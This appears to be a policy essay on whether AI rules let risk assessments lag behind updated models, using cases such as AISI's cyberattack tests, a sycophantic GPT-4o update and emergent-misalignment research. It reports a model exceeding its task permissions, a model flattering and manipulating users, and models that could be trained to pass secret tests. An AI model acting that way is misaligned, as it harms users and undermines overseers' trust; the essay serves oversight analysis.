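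xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His reply answered the charge that nobody had done the tests, but until August the public had no results to examine. xAI published cards more promptly after that, including the one for Grok 4.1.

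### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed work on the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face was another reason for the slowdown. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

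GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model sometimes did things its task or permissions did not allow.

This is the strongest evidence in the record that a developer's own judgement can stop an update. Pressure to approve an update despite its problems is probably strongest for a point release like this one, since the previous version was already on sale and the company had announced no new generation. A compute threshold would not have caught the problem, and a test of capability alone might also have missed it, because a model can become less obedient without becoming more skilled.

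OpenAI's framework does provide grounds for such a decision. A Safeguards Report can rely on the claim that the model consistently follows instructions, and a model that exceeds its authority undermines that claim. The company's six-monthly check for the EU, by contrast, exempts a model whose capabilities have not materially changed, and does not mention the model's propensities.

Because OpenAI shelved the release, it also did not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, so the public learned of the failed tests from the press. The results could still matter for the version on sale. If both versions come from one pre-training run, the Guidelines treat them as one model, and a signatory that finds a dangerous tendency in the later version has to consider whether the earlier one shares it.

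## Do the rules let risk assessment fall behind the models in use?

OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But a developer could miss such a problem, or decide that an update was too small to check. Customers would then be using one version of the model while the latest risk assessment described an earlier one. The assessment lag is how long this lasts.

The argument that the rules let risk assessment lag well behind the models in use has three premises. An update can change a model's risk without making it a new model under the law. The developer is the first to decide whether the change is large enough to need a new assessment. Developers also have reasons to judge changes small, and outsiders can rarely check those judgments.

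### Updates that changed what a model does

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated cyberattack. The simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

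AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had been unable to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concludes that capabilities can jump without a new model release. Under the Guidelines, two checkpoints from one pre-training run are the same model.

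With only ten attempts, the newer checkpoint would do at least this much better about 18% of the time even if the two were equally good at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the improvement is still very uncertain. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

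It is also unclear which checkpoint customers had. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic released to participants in its Project Glasswing. It isn't established that AISI tested the same two, but if it did, its first published results described a weaker model than the one in use. Anthropic's own assessment may have covered the stronger version anyway.

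The second case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

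Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process did not test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' ratings. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

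OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became, and it calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It worried about harm to users' mental health and judgement, which is very different from the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The case is better evidence that a developer can misjudge how much an update will change a model. OpenAI had experienced testers and a lot of data, but it expected a minor change and had to reverse the update within days.

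Narrow training can also have much broader effects than intended. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (for example, that AIs should enslave humans), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

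Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A developer that tests a model with only a few questions may therefore happen to choose ones that it still answers well. The researchers also varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning. They were looking for a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned overall, and found no strong example.

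These experiments are good evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's tendencies in areas the developer did not mean to touch, which is all the premise requires. They don't establish how often ordinary updates go wrong in this way. The researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, whereas a developer would try to remove it, and they observed disturbing answers to test questions rather than actual attacks.

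### Who decides that a change is material

The Code and SB 53 both support the second premise. A signatory applies the Code's "reasonable grounds" test to its own model, and a large developer in California writes its own criteria. The usual reply is that the Code doesn't rely on this judgement alone, because the results of lighter tests and monitoring can also make a full assessment necessary.

This reply is partly convincing. "Reasonable grounds" is partly an objective standard, so a company can't avoid it by ignoring test results that would worry anyone else. Samwald and colleagues also list many ways to monitor a model in use, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. Once a year, a signatory must review whether it has followed its own framework, and record and explain any departures, including skipped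 trigger points.

The GPT-4o update predates these duties, but it is a useful test of them. OpenAI changed the model deliberately, so the Code would have required a full assessment before launch if the change was material. The Code's examples of risky propensities include misalignment with human intent and a tendency to manipulate, and extreme sycophancy arguably fits both. But OpenAI expected a subtle change and had reassuring test results, so it would probably have concluded that no full assessment was required.

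A full assessment must include open-ended testing, in which people look for behaviour that nobody has predicted, but the lighter tests need not include it. A developer therefore must run the testing most likely to reveal an unexpected change only when it already has grounds to think the change is material, or when the next six-monthly report is due.

Monitoring caught GPT-4o's sycophancy within about two days, but sycophancy is a fault that ordinary users can see and have reason to complain about. Someone who finds that an updated model has become better at breaking into networks won't complain. Signs of misuse in malware or on forums would appear later, if at all, and the damage may have been done by then.

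How long the lag can last depends on the rule. For a signatory's most capable models, the six-monthly report limits it to about half a year, unless an exception applies. The Code sets no such limit for a signatory's other models. In California, a large developer that considers every update insubstantial could in principle go without a new transparency report for as long as it sells the model. It would have to defend those decisions if the attorney general challenged them, but it would have no deadline for reviewing them.

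### Incentives to find changes small

A full assessment costs money and can delay a release, so a developer gains by deciding that an update doesn't need one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if a law applies only once a model has dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. The paper is discussing which developers a law should cover, but the point also applies to updates. If a test finds a large gain in hacking ability, the developer has a duty to reassess the model, which it can avoid by not running the test.

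All of this can happen without bad faith. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o mainly because users liked it, and companies are inclined to trust users' approval as evidence. ARI, a US advocacy group, goes further and accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises or finding ways around them in the past two years. That is a reason to distrust rules that companies write for themselves, but it is weaker evidence about updates, because rewriting a policy is different from misjudging a particular model.

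The Code addresses the incentive problem in several ways. One way to meet its rules on responsibility is to have risk monitored by a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The Code also asks signatories to give staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and not to retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities. Companies have commercial reasons for caution as well. OpenAI had to reverse its GPT-4o update in public, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no regulator had told it to.

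In the EU, some outsiders can check models for themselves. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must also let them see any chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The signatory can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. If a company quietly releases a version that is much better at hacking, an outsider can therefore find out without relying on the company's tests.

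But the signatory sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and it does not have to give them access for risks where the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators may also not know that a version has changed. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update, so an evaluator who had finished testing in March would have had no particular reason to start again in late April. Requiring signatories to tell their evaluators about every change to the version they test would add almost no burden.

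The Commission can now evaluate models itself and demand documents, so a company that deliberately misclassifies an update risks being caught, especially since signatories must keep records of key decisions. These powers are less useful against honest mistakes, because the Commission has to suspect that something changed before it knows what to ask for. California's attorney general has the same problem and depends even more on whistleblowers and published documents.

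### Twenty business days in a 60-day cycle

Fully testing every update would remove the need to decide which ones are material, but it would leave testers less time for the updates that matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it makes little sense to require significant disclosures for every minor tweak to a model or the software around it. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At the Code's usual 20 business days each, full tests of those updates would have taken 100 business days, or about 40% of the working year, and testing smaller changes would have added to that.

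Major releases are different. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Ignoring public holidays, there were 41 business days in between, so 20 business days of testing would have taken about half of them. To finish the day before Opus 5.5 was released, testers would have had to start by 25 August, just 32 days after Opus 5 came out.

A proper assessment is still possible at this pace of releases. Anthropic may well have started work on Opus 5.5 long before it released Opus 5, and evaluators can work in parallel. But testing that starts four weeks before a release often has to use an unfinished checkpoint. The Mythos Preview results suggest that this is risky, since a later checkpoint may be considerably better at what testers are measuring. Repeating the most important tests on the final weights would remove most of this risk.

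If major updates came every four weeks, even this would stop working, because one team would have to start testing each version the day it finished testing the previous one. It would have no time to investigate surprising results.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead require a new assessment whenever a model's behaviour has changed by a set amount. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts how to measure this. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) start with a provider that develops a new version of its own model, and ask which changes should make that version a distinct model. The European Commission (2025) says the collection containing their study informed the Guidelines, but it decided in the final text that a provider's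 own later development never creates a new model.

The experts prefer to compare capability profiles. Testers estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains before and after the change, and add up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose Heron 5 has levels of 3.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and Heron 5.5 has 3.1, 3.4, 2.5 and 2.3. The distance is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. If a regulator had set the limit at 0.7, Heron 5.5 would need a new assessment. The regulator could instead use only the largest single difference, here 0.4. The experts favour the sum because it counts every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly, which makes gradual drift easier to track.

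This measure suits the experts' question of when a model has broadly become a different one, but it is a poor guide to risk. A version that has lost abilities can measure as far from the original as one that has gained them. A large gain in hacking ability alone may barely change the results across four broad domains, so the measure could have missed the difference between the Mythos Preview checkpoints. It would almost certainly have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was not a change in ability. The experts acknowledge that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave a propensity profile to future work.

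Their other direct method compares individual answers. Testers give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and calculate how far their agreement exceeds what two unrelated models of equal accuracy would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two versions each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. Two unrelated models with this accuracy would agree about 65% of the time, so κ is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.71. If the two versions gave identical answers, κ would be 1. Comparing their scores would not show that they disagree on one question in ten.

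This method can detect narrow changes, but only in areas where someone has written suitable questions. Cybersecurity questions might have distinguished the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, although multiple-choice questions are a weak substitute for testing a model on a 32-step attack. OpenAI would have needed questions about sycophancy, but its launch process included none.

Both methods also exclude prompts, tools and other software around the model, because these don't change the model as the experts define it. So Heron 5's command line would never trigger an assessment, whatever threshold a regulator chose. The experts don't set a threshold themselves, because they consider that a policy choice.

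Pacchiardi and colleagues consider letting a provider assess a range of future changes in advance. The AI Act already allows this for high-risk AI systems that keep learning in use, as long as the provider planned for the changes in its first assessment. To do the same for general-purpose models, a provider would need to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. The experts know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon. Zhang and colleagues have made a little progress. They used a model's internal activity before a narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such predictions might one day help testers decide where to look, but they are far from guaranteeing that an update is safe.

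### Fixed intervals

Reassessing models on fixed dates doesn't require anyone to judge whether an update counts as a new model. If a developer must reassess its models every T months and releases updates at random times, the average delay between an update and its assessment is T/2 months, and the maximum is T. Under the Code's six-month interval, the average delay is three months. Fixed dates are also the most natural solution for models that keep learning from their users, because these models have no separate updates to classify.

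How much can change in the meantime? In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over t months, that is growth by a factor of

2^(t / 4.7)

On this trend, the length of these tasks would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, and by about 1.3 in the 60 days between Opus 5 and 5.5. Successive versions of one model may improve more slowly, because the trend covers the best models from all developers. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above it. Six months between assessments is probably too long for a developer's strongest model if the company judges most updates immaterial, and about right if it takes seriously the duty to reassess before material changes.

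Regular reports limit how long a problem goes unexamined, but they can do little about harm that happens quickly. For example, OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update within a week, so the model would most likely have been back to normal by the next reporting date.

### Compute

The amount of added training is the easiest trigger to apply, and a developer can usually calculate it before starting an update. But all three cases would fall well below the one-third threshold that the Commission uses for outside modifiers, although this is only almost certain where the developer has not disclosed its compute.

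The insecure-code experiment is the most extreme. Suppose someone trained Heron 5, with its 400 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That is 3 million tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP

Heron 5 took 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly six million times as much as the update. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the update would also cover every correction of a model's tone.

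OpenAI has not published the compute for the GPT-4o update, but the update consisted of post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from mid-2025 that all of a model's post-training takes 10% to 20% of its training compute, up from about 1% in earlier models. By those estimates, a developer could redo all of a model's post-training and still use less than a third of the model's original training compute. They also point out that more thinking time can improve models' results on many tasks without adding to training compute. AISI saw this in Mythos Preview, whose results kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A developer that raised such a limit for its customers could make a model better at hacking without training it further.

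A much lower threshold could still be useful as a backstop. A regulator might require a full assessment once the training compute added since the last assessment reached 1% of the original training compute. DeepSeek's R1 would have passed that threshold. But developers would have an incentive to stay just below it, so it could not be the only rule.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question of what counts as a new model by having the law cover companies above a certain size, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in any model it is training, storing or using, and how it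 looked for them. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

The company would then have to cover Heron 5.5 in its regular report whether it is a new model, an update or a new product built on an old one. It could not leave a version out because of its name or its pre-training run. The report would also include internal versions, which matters after the attack on Hugging Face. Since the company must disclose how it looked for dangerous properties, it can't hide a decision not to look, which deals with part of the incentive problem.

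But between reports, the company still decides what counts as a "substantial" gain or risk. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, so this rule would not have required it to disclose anything before the launch either. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities would remain hard to detect and measure. They argue that this difficulty comes from AI itself, whereas lawmakers create the difficulty of counting models. That seems right, but most of the assessment lag comes from the difficulty of detecting and measuring new capabilities.

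Their approach also leaves out smaller companies, such as a start-up that made a downloaded model dangerous. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models spreading beyond the largest developers. They are more confident about handling companies that split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one.

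SB 53 is already partly a law of this kind, because its heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its public models at once, resemble the regular disclosures Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind.

### How the rules would treat the three cases

The table assumes that the original provider made each change and released the result to customers.

| Rule | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Sycophantic GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained on insecure code |
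|---|---|---|---|
| The Code as it stands | Full assessment before release if the developer finds the gain material | Probably no full assessment before launch | Full assessment only if some test or user reveals the problem |
| Distance between capability profiles | No trigger if the gain is mostly in hacking | No trigger | Probably no trigger |
| Agreement between answers | Trigger with good cybersecurity questions | Trigger with questions about sycophancy | Trigger if the questions happen to reveal the misalignment |
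| Assessment every six months | Up to six months late | Probably withdrawn before the next date | Up to six months late, and only if testers look for it |
| A third of the original compute | Almost certainly no trigger | Almost certainly no trigger | No trigger |
| Disclosure by the company | Before release if it expects a substantial gain, otherwise in the next report | Next report at the earliest | First report after it discovers the problem |

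No rule in the table would reliably have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o before launch. A six-monthly assessment would come too late, a third of the original compute is too high a threshold, and capability profiles don't measure sycophancy. The other rules depend on a test that OpenAI did not have or on an expectation that turned out to be wrong. The Mythos Preview gain is easier to detect. AISI found it by rerunning the same attack simulation, and any developer with a similar simulation could rerun it before each release.

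This suggests a fairly modest change to the Code. The AI Office could specify a short set of tests that signatories must run on every version they release, including versions with new tools or weaker safeguards, and require them to submit the results whether or not they think the change is material. Most of these tests could run overnight, and small updates would still take little work. A marked change in the results would require a full assessment, and the six-monthly report would remain as a backstop. The signatory would no longer decide alone which updates need closer review.

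The AI Office would have to keep some of the tests secret, or developers might train their models to do well on them. It would also have to add tests as new problems emerged. For example, a list written in early 2025 would probably not have included a test for sycophancy.
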